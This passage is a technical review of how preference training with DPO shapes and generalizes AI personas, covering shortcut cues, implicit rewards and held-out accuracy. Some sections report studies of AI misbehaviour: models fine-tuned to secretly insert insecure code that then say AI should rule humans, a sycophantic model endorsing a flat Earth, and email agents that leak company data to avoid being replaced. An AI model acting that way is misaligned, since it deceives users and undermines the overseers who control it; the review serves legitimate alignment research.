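Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the persona. A poetic persona consists largely of vocabulary and rhythm, so a model that learns those has learned much of the character. Candour is different, because a developer who wants a candid assistant wants it to be candid even in a one-sentence reply.

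### When each side of a pair has its own author

*DCRM* (2025) groups preference datasets by whether both responses come from the same source and by how the developer assigns the labels. Maiya and colleagues' pipeline belongs to the group with different sources and a fixed label, because the teacher's response is always the chosen one.

In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much such a fixed label gives away. Suppose that a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's, and that the two models write independently. A classifier that looks only at this feature, and guesses when both responses have it or both lack it, has an accuracy of

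$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the teacher opens 80% of its replies with a sympathetic stock phrase and the student does so in 5%, a model that checks only for that phrase can reach 87.5% accuracy. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower that figure. Averaging across topics can also hide a cue. The teacher might use more bullet points than the student when giving advice and fewer when discussing code, so bullet points would predict the label within each topic but not overall.

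To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues started from a dataset in which many models had written the responses and a judge model had ranked them. They kept the prompts but generated new responses with two models from the same family, always labeling the larger model's response as preferred. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) had proposed this as a less expensive alternative to a judge. A small model, OLMo 2 1B, gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost 0.1 points when trained on the two-model data, averaged over several model pairs. Yet in the team's training runs, reward accuracy was about 27% higher on the two-model data.

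Length was a cue in some of these datasets. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the pairs from Qwen3 models and 87% of those from Gemma 2 models, compared with 55% in the original data. But in pairs from OLMo 2 models, the chosen response was longer less than half the time, and training on them still gave poor results. The team therefore trained a simple classifier on formatting features such as bold text, leaving out length. On answers to maths problems, it scored a randomly selected chosen response above a randomly selected rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of OLMo 2 models and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

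Curci and colleagues found that drawing responses from nine models, without a judge, raised the average benchmark gain for three of four trained models. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The gains were still well below those from the original data, so variety accounted for only part of the difference. The researchers didn't remove the cues directly, so they haven't proved that the cues caused the poor results.

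The team measured general ability, whereas a persona developer wants some changes in style. But the repetitive openings in mo's experiment show that a cue can end up in a model's writing. Using a judge to label preferences doesn't necessarily prevent this either. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote replies about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels based on model size.

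A preference label may not determine what the model learns, even when its meaning seems obvious. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained a model on pairs of answers to 3,500 maths problems, with every combination of right and wrong answers. The model's score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Much of the useful signal must therefore have come from something other than correctness.

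### Why more pairs of the same kind don't help

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO on a simple model whose reward is a weighted sum of features. Some features determine which response is better, and others only correlate with it. At the start of training, each feature's weight grows in proportion to its average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If candour distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one in 60% of pairs and a stock phrase does so in 80%, the weight on the phrase grows a third faster.

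A cue can also gain weight without being more common in chosen responses, because training gives it some of the weight that should go to a correlated trait. Both effects depend on how the developer makes the pairs, so they remain even with unlimited data. The proof assumes that reward margins stay small, but the team found the same pattern in a small neural network. When they reversed the correlations at test time, the network's accuracy was about 25% whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

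They also trained Llama 3.2 1B to recommend hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better choice, while irrelevant details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with it. The remedy they tested was to add ties, which are pairs of equally good options with the winner picked at random. In a tie, favouring the street number is wrong half the time, and confident mistakes cost more under the DPO loss than correct guesses save. Their LessWrong post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, gives the results:

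| Training data | Correlations as in training | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ greatly in the irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With ties that differ little in them | 91% | 82% | 77% |

A developer with only a normal held-out split would have seen 92% for both of the top two models.

Ties can also test whether a model rewards surface features. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) hold some ties out of training and average the squared reward margins on them. The two responses in a tie differ only in surface features, so any margin must come from those features. A persona developer could pair a candid reply with a padded version of the same reply and check whether the model gives the padded one a much higher implicit reward. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) finds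 comparable pairs automatically by scoring whether two responses state the same fact.

Training on pairs of nearly equal responses can do harm if the developer always marks one as better. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three parts by how much the two responses' quality ratings differed, and sampled 5,000 pairs from each. Training on the pairs with large differences gave higher reward accuracy and better win rates than training on those with small differences. Matched persona pairs may avoid this problem, since their responses can differ clearly in the trait even when they look alike.

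### How implicit rewards cope with new data

The reward accuracy in a DPO log is based on the implicit reward, which is more sensitive to some changes in the data than a separate reward model is. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward model on the same preferences, using Gemma and Mistral models with two to seven billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training dataset. Across five settings with shifted data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and by up to 7 points.

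In three of the settings, the team trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others. The separate reward model beat the implicit reward in over 90% of these comparisons, compared with 52% on familiar data. Another setting kept the prompts but used responses from a different model, and the last moved from summaries of Reddit posts to those of news articles. The difference also affected later training. When the two rewards labelled fresh responses for two more rounds of DPO, the model trained with the separate reward reached a 13.9% win rate against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the one trained with the implicit reward.

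In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the weakness to the exact words in the training responses. Both kinds of reward can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. A separate reward model encodes the whole response as a list of numbers, its hidden representation, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The implicit reward instead comes from the probabilities of the individual tokens.

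After one small training step on a pair, a separate reward model changes its reward for a new response $\bar y$ in proportion to

$$\big\langle h(\bar y),\; h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation of a response together with its prompt. The reward rises if the new response's representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Representations tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains too.

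For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens. Take a token $t$ that follows context $c$ in the chosen response and a token $\bar t$ that follows context $\bar c$ in the new one. Their contribution is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[\bar t = t] - \pi(\bar t\mid c) - \pi(t\mid \bar c) + \sum_v \pi(v\mid c)\,\pi(v\mid \bar c),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\bar t = t]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and $v$ runs over all tokens. Tokens in the rejected response contribute with the opposite sign.

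Suppose the model gives "Yes" and "Indeed" a probability of 50% each in both contexts, and the chosen response has "Yes". The coefficient is then $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5$ for a new response with "Yes" and $0 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = -0.5$ for one with "Indeed". The probabilities of the two synonyms sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other. Similarly, lowering the probability of a rejected response can raise that of its paraphrase.

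This derivation assumes that hidden representations stay fixed during training. For responses one token long, Razin and colleagues also proved that an implicit reward can rank every training pair correctly and still have exactly 50% accuracy on responses that never appeared in training. Training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" changes the log-probabilities of "Indeed" and "Nope" by the same amount, so the model doesn't learn to rank one above the other. A separate reward model can rank them correctly if its representations group the words by meaning.

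### Perfect on new prompts, wrong on paraphrases

An experiment by Razin and colleagues closely resembles a test of a persona. In each prompt, the team asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, which were always the chosen ones, and four expressing disagreement. They trained four small language models, this time updating all the weights.

| Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
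|---|---|---|
| Original responses, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased responses, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased responses, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

A developer who held out only prompts would have seen a perfect score. When the responses were paraphrased, training had nearly always shifted probability toward disagreement.

The experiment is extreme because it used only eight different responses, whereas even a small persona dataset has hundreds. The team's larger experiments, with six models of one to eight billion parameters, show a milder and less regular effect:

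| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
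| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on maths, the implicit reward's accuracy fell from 97% on familiar pairs to near chance on maths problems from another source. But it scored 10 points higher than the separate reward model on maths and code after training on general chat, so an implicit reward that is sensitive to wording doesn't always fail on new topics.

Lin and colleagues found that implicit rewards did about the same on familiar data and worse on new prompts, while Razin and colleagues found that they did worse on familiar chat data and better on maths and code. The studies used different models and datasets, which may explain why their results differ. Both found that implicit rewards did worse when responses were worded differently from those in training, as a persona model's own replies nearly always will be.

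Razin and colleagues also tested a suggestion from other researchers that an implicit reward is less accurate because the language model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They proved that recognizing correct responses doesn't require being able to write them. They then trained models to recognize a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified such routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the separate reward model's 98.0%, although the language model never wrote one.

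The implicit reward uses representations of unfinished responses, which may be misleading, but they didn't explain its weakness, because separate reward models that also used them didn't have the same weakness. The reference model didn't explain it either, since implicit rewards computed without one still did worse.

### Dataset size, random seeds and wrong labels

There is little direct evidence on very small preference sets. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained models to write sonnets and scored the sonnets' overlap with reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. DPO added 0.19 points with 97 pairs and 0.28 with 65 pairs. It added nothing with 325 pairs, probably because those pairs came from only 65 prompts, so the model trained repeatedly on the same prompts with slightly different rejected continuations.

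Adding more pairs may matter little once a preference set is large. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), DPO scored 80.6 on one measure with 5,000 pairs, 80.9 with 15,000 and 80.3 with 20,000. Neither study trained a persona, so they don't show how many pairs it takes to train a trait.

Changing the random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the training data, doesn't always make much difference. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to train a four-billion-parameter model to describe its own internal activity. Across five seeds, its score for conveying the gist rose by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the gain from a variant of DPO ranged from 2.3 to 3.5 points across three seeds. But models trained on identical data can still generalize differently, so a stable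 average on one test doesn't guarantee stable behaviour elsewhere.

Wrong labels do more damage when they follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* flipped labels in Anthropic's dialogue data at five rates and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO at each rate. Random flips lowered reward accuracy gradually, from 63.3% at the lowest rate to 57.0% at the highest. Flips that depended on response length lowered it to 51.7% by the second-lowest rate. Mistakes linked to length teach the model a rule about length instead of partly canceling out as random mistakes do.

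Disputed labels are common in public data. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five datasets with a reward model, which agreed with the label for only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of them. They filtered on several signals of quality to build a mixture that was 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets and did better on key benchmarks.

Labels in a teacher–student pipeline can also be wrong about the trait. If both models answer a question candidly, a model trained on the pair learns only how the teacher writes and nothing about candour. A developer can have a judge check which response shows more of the trait and drop pairs with no clear difference.

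### What the chosen responses contribute

The quality of the chosen responses strongly affects the results. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (August 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on response pairs whose quality they controlled. Improving the chosen responses while holding the quality gap within each pair roughly constant raised the win rate on a general benchmark by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by changing only the rejected responses raised the win rate by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

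They also derived what a model would learn if it minimized the DPO loss perfectly. Write $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the distributions that the chosen and rejected responses come from, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent. The resulting model is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

If the rejected responses come from the reference model, as they do in the Maiya pipeline, and $\beta = 1$, the result is $\pi_w$, so the student would copy the teacher's entire way of writing, including its stock phrases. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the student would exaggerate the differences between the teacher's writing and its own. If the teacher were four times as likely as the student to write a given reply, the student's probability of writing it would be multiplied by $4^{10}$, about a million, before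 rescaling. Real training moves in this direction but stops far short of it.

The formula also shows why the source of the rejected responses matters for a persona, even if their quality matters little. If the teacher writes both responses, one with the constitution and one without, its habitual phrases are about equally common in both and largely cancel, leaving a difference that is closer to the effect of the constitution.

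### Narrow data with broad effects

Pan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone gave results close to those of DPO with newly generated rejected responses. Experiments with supervised fine-tuning are therefore also relevant, and in some of them, training on a narrow dataset changed a model's behaviour far beyond the dataset's topic.

In the best-known case, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. A held-out set of coding tasks would have shown only that the model had learned to write insecure code.

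The model had learned more than the wording of the code. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a security class, the misalignment almost disappeared. One explanation, based on Anthropic's account of personas, is that secretly sabotaging a user's code suggests a malicious character the model could already simulate, while helping a teacher doesn't.

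Later work produced stronger effects from other narrow data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also reverse misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues restored a misaligned model's good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

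These effects depend on details that a developer might not expect to matter. Betley and colleagues found less misalignment when they trained on fewer distinct examples of insecure code for the same number of steps. In another experiment, they trained a model on number sequences with sinister associations, and misalignment appeared only when questions had a format similar to the training data.

The starting model matters too. When mo trained a sycophantic persona into two Llama models, the 8-billion-parameter model endorsed a user's claim that the Earth is flat, while the 70-billion-parameter model praised the user's curiosity but kept to the facts.

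Training on a few hundred candour pairs could therefore teach a model little more than the teacher's phrasing, or make it blunt with someone who is grieving and wants only comfort. Its held-out accuracy could be 90% in either case. To find out how far the trait generalizes, the developer needs test conversations where candour is welcome and others where it isn't.

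## Whether models with equal scores generalize alike

Suppose a developer has trained ten personas on the same kind of pairs, and every model that scored about 90% stayed in character when users argued with it. The developer could then expect an eleventh model that scored about 90% to stay in character too, without knowing which features of the pairs it had learned. Researchers have found a similar regularity in many image classifiers and, in November 2026, in personas. But they have also found training pipelines whose models score the same yet behave differently on new data.

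### Image classifiers on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out images like its training data and on shifted images, which came from another source, a later year or a new place. The two accuracies often lay close to a straight line:

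$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform, which turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each point is harder to gain. When Recht and colleagues retested CIFAR-10 models on new images, the best model's accuracy fell 3 percentage points and an older one's fell more than 12, but on the probit scale both fell by 0.45. A model that scored 90% on the old images should therefore score about 80% on the new ones.

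The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection of similar images | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | A new collection of similar images | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
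| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its regularization or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues point out that where such a line holds, the best model on familiar data is also the best choice for shifted data. To forecast how well that model will do on shifted data, a developer also needs $a$ and $b$, and finding them requires measuring several models on that data.

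### Personas on a line

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found similar lines for two personas, one that gives unsafe advice and one that is sycophantic. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers in a single domain, such as medicine, and varied the learning rate, dataset size and other settings. They then used a judge model to measure the share of replies that showed the persona, both in that domain and in others, such as do-it-yourself projects. In each of the 14 pairs of domains in their main comparison, one line relating the two shares fitted all five models with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9.

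A harder test is to predict the results of a model that was not used to fit the line. On this test, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models' results followed different lines. For example, after training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, OLMo 3 7B had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

The slope also depended on which layers of the network the team trained. It was 0.63 from medical to do-it-yourself questions when they updated only the first three layers, and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Two models that give unsafe medical advice equally often can therefore differ in how often they give unsafe do-it-yourself advice. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, and the sycophantic persona was about as common in new domains as in the training domain.

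This is the best evidence for the indicator, but it concerns a different score. Mukherjee and colleagues judged what models wrote after supervised fine-tuning rather than how well they ranked pairs after DPO. They also changed only the topic of the prompts, which still asked for advice, so the lines don't cover long contracts, coding tasks or users who argue.

### Where the line breaks

Under some shifts, accuracy on the original data had no linear relationship with accuracy on the new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from those hospitals, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained high when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

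They offer a simple theory of when to expect a line. Picture two classes as two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. In the shifted data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor $\alpha$ and their spread by a factor $\gamma$, and their centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the paper proves that

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}),$$

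with an error that shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. In such a space, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so moving the clouds that way hardly affects it. The theory doesn't explain everything, since it has no constant term to match the drop of 0.45 on CIFAR-10. But it correctly suggested that the type of noise added to an image would matter. With noise that varied in the same way as the images themselves, $R^2$ was 0.93, compared with 0.44 for ordinary random noise.

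The proof requires the shift to be unrelated to what the model has learned, which may not be true of a persona. If a model recognizes chosen responses by the teacher's friendly openings, a coding task in which nobody would open that way changes the feature the model relies on. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels and irrelevant features can be enough to cause this, and that it can also happen when shortcut cues are present.

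### Neighbouring checkpoints

Miller and colleagues also tested networks after every epoch of training, and these checkpoints stayed on the line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The linear relationship can therefore hold within a single training run. But a fit that covers all of training, including early epochs when a network is still poor, is little help in choosing between two late checkpoints.

Suppose the slope is 1 and models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale, or about one percentage point near 90%. If the models' familiar accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale, so that most lie between about 78% and 96%, their correlation with shifted accuracy is 0.995. Among late checkpoints alone, whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.03, or about half a point, the correlation falls to 0.51 even though the scatter is the same.

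Measurement error lowers the correlation further. If the developer uses 100 held-out pairs, and any two checkpoints differ on five of them, the correlation between *measured* accuracy and shifted accuracy is only about 0.16. The developer can use the line to tell that 90% is clearly better than 75%, but it is almost no help in choosing between 90% and 89%.

### Same pipeline, different seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied models with nearly identical accuracy on familiar data. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. To look for such models, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times, changing only the random seed. They tested all 50 on ImageNet, on corrupted versions of its images, and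 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The seed mattered a lot for pixelated images and very little for ObjectNet, so an underspecified pipeline can still produce models that perform similarly on some kinds of new data. Ordinary accuracy did not predict which models would do well on corrupted images, since the 95% confidence interval for every correlation included zero. This is compatible with the linear trend that Miller and colleagues found, because the 50 models differed so little in ordinary accuracy.

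The paper's experiment on BERT, an early language model, is closer to persona training. The team pretrained BERT with five random seeds, then fine-tuned each version with 20 more to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The team then measured how much a pronoun's gender affected whether each model linked it to an occupation, and compared this with the share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, so models with almost the same score relied on a stereotype to quite different degrees.

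### Why held-out pairs can't settle the matter

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example without a neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, infections first grow at a daily rate of $\tau - 1/D$, where $\tau$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A disease with $\tau = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with $\tau = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Early case counts therefore fit both, including any counts that a forecaster held back as a test. Yet at the peak, the first disease infects 30% of the population at once and the second less than 5%.

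The same argument about a persona has four premises:

1. Many rules rank the developer's pairs correctly. A model might favour candour, the teacher's phrasing, or candour only about the topics in the training prompts.
2. Held-out pairs made in the same way can't separate rules that agree on nearly all such pairs. If two rules disagree on 1% of them, their accuracies differ by at most one point, and there is a 37% chance that 100 held-out pairs include no disagreement at all.
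3. The rules lead to different behaviour in conversations unlike the training data.
4. Training doesn't reliably pick the rule that the developer intended.

If all four are true, the score can't show which rule the model learned. To find out, the developer needs conversations in which the rules conflict. The first three are hard to dispute for pairs from a teacher–student pipeline.

The fourth is less certain. The five models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied mostly fell near the same lines, which suggests that language models are much more likely to learn some rules than others. If the rule they learned were usually the intended character, models with equal scores would behave alike in practice, even though the pairs didn't require it. A study by Anthropic researchers and fellows tested whether a model's earlier training text affects which rule it learns.

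### One cheese dataset, two sets of values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chats in which the assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant would have these preferences if it valued affordable things, favoured American things, or just liked those cheeses.

The team wrote two specifications of the assistant's character. One attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other to support for America. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents about each specification. The pro-America set released with *Model Spec Midtraining* has 6,400 documents, including invented product reviews, forum threads and audit reports about an assistant called Llama that judges cheese by whether it represents American identity and supports American industry. An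 author explains in the paper's online discussion that the base models had no chat training at this stage, so they had not yet learned that they were Llama.

The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train both copies on the same cheese chats and tested them on subjects the chats didn't cover. The first model consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The team repeated the training with four seeds. They also trained other models on the documents and general chats instead of the cheese chats. These models showed the wider values less, so the documents and the cheese chats both contributed.

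Suppose we turned the chats into preference pairs, with cream cheese chosen and Brie rejected. Both models should rank new pairs of this kind about equally well, because the two specifications lead to the same choices. Both could then score 95% despite having different values. To tell them apart, a developer would need pairs such as an expensive Vermont cheddar against a cheap imported cheese, and a random held-out split of the original data would contain few or none.

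The experiment shows that fine-tuning data alone doesn't always determine a model's wider values. This matters to a persona developer who starts from someone else's model and can't know everything it was trained on. The experiment is deliberately simple, though, and its documents state the intended value outright. It doesn't show that wider values are random when nothing has steered them.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a safety test on models that already had chat training. Each model acted as a company's email agent, learned that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company information. With both the documents and fine-tuning on short conversations, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, lowered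 it only to 48% and 14%.

The documents mattered most when fine-tuning data was scarce. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. When a developer has only a few hundred pairs, the model's earlier training has more influence on how it generalizes. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of one set of documents tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

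### From pairwise choices to behaviour elsewhere

A developer could also use pairwise choices to describe a model's values and then check whether the description holds in other settings. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, did this with an existing set of 43,960 questions, each of which makes a model trade off two values from a set of 3,302. The value that the model's answer favoured more counted as the winner. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these results, estimating a strength for each value in place of a reward.

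Each model's ranking was fitted on 90% of the contests and used to predict the other 10%, over 50 random splits. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 85.6%. These figures measure the accuracy of a ranking that describes a model, not of the model itself, but they raise the same question about what a held-out score predicts.

The second test used Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which an AI auditor holds long conversations with a model and scores them. Hua and colleagues tested four models with high held-out accuracy on 20 pairs of values, running each pair four times. Within each model, the higher-ranked value scored higher in the conversations more often than expected by chance. The result was weaker for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because its values were closer in strength. Its gap between "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" was 1.73, which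 implies that the first wins 85% of the time, while Grok-4's gap of 7.10 implies a near certainty. The rankings predicted differences between models for only some pairs of models.

The models' value rankings predicted refusals poorly. When Hua and colleagues rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, the models didn't become more willing to help overall. They suggest that training had given the models something like hard rules about refusing, which overrode their other values. The study also provides no evidence that *higher* held-out accuracy means better transfer, because only models with high accuracy were tested in conversations.

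Other work on value rankings is mixed. *LitmusValues* (Chiu et al., 2026) reports that the priorities models show in moral dilemmas predict risky behaviour on a separate benchmark. But *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2026) found that models gave less weight to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal values such as user autonomy, in open-ended settings than in multiple-choice questions. Ranking two finished replies is closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to having an open-ended conversation with a user.

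### A direct test of the indicator

No published study appears to have used many training runs to compare held-out pair accuracy with a persona's strength in unfamiliar conversations. The work by Mukherjee and colleagues comes closest, and a developer could adapt its design to DPO.

For example, the developer could train one persona on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, use ten seeds for each size, and save ten checkpoints from each run. The developer would then measure the reward accuracy of all 400 checkpoints on the same 1,000 held-out pairs. Each checkpoint would also answer 200 prompts unlike the training data, including arguments, contracts and coding tasks, and a judge would score how well the replies fit the character. At the speed Barla and colleagues reported for an 8-billion-parameter model, generating and judging these 80,000 replies would take about 50 hours on one processor.

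The developer would then need to calculate the correlation between runs separately from the correlation within them, because the two can have opposite signs. In this invented example, each run has three checkpoints, in order of training:

| Run | Held-out accuracy | Persona score in unfamiliar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 pairs | 84%, 87%, 90% | 60, 57, 54 |
| 2,000 pairs | 90%, 93%, 96% | 75, 72, 69 |

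The two checkpoints with 90% held-out accuracy have persona scores of 54 and 75. Across all six checkpoints, the correlation between accuracy and persona score is 0.54, because the run with more data did better on both measures. Within each run the correlation is −1, so a developer who kept the most accurate checkpoint would keep the one with the lowest persona score.

A handful of checkpoints can't settle the question, because a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ points is very uncertain when $n$ is small. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

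$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

| Independent models | 95% interval around a measured correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 8 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 |

With eight models, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a nearly perfect relationship or with none. Eight checkpoints from one run are even less informative because they aren't independent. For the same reason, the 400 points in the design above count as only 40 independent runs.

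The developer should also check how much persona scores vary among runs with nearly the same accuracy, since a correlation depends on how different the runs are. If the runs between 89% and 91% accuracy all had persona scores from 70 to 75, a new model's 90% would help predict its persona score in conversations like those in the test. If their scores ranged from 40 to 90, the developer would still have to test each new model in such conversations.

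## Whether the persona holds in other chats

A chat can differ from the training pairs in several ways, and a persona that holds under one of these differences may not hold under another. A user may raise a new topic, ask the model to drop its character, or continue a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies. A chat can also run for hours or be about a painful subject.

A random held-out split barely tests whether the persona holds in other kinds of chats. In Maiya and colleagues' pipeline, each preference pair has one user message and no earlier conversation, so every held-out pair has the same form.

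| How the chat differs | Example | Does a random split of such pairs cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt on a familiar topic | Another bad poem | Yes |
| New topic | A tax return, when no prompt in the data is about tax | No |
| Request to drop the character | "Stop the act and answer normally" | Only if training prompts include such requests |
| Earlier replies in another voice | The user switches models halfway through | No |
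| Long conversation | Fifty turns on one program | No |
| Emotional conversation | A user describes a bereavement | At most the opening message |

### New topics, users and wordings

Mukherjee and colleagues' results on new topics, described in the previous section, are fairly encouraging. Changing ordinary training settings also made little difference to how far a persona of a given strength spread. When they trained Qwen2.5 14B to give unsafe advice, the slope of the line relating the persona's strength to its spread differed by at most 0.13 between training all the weights and training a small set of added ones. Changing the penalty on large weights had an equally small effect.

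New kinds of user may be harder. Li, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, fine-tuned eleven models to play characters described in the prompt. The training conversations had four turns, the users had English-language profiles, and the characters were real people, such as the pianist Yiruma. The team then tested three kinds of change:

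- users with German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean backgrounds, who wrote in those languages
- fictional characters from literature, film, theatre and games
- eight-turn conversations made by combining two shorter ones, or four-turn conversations with a few words of the last question changed

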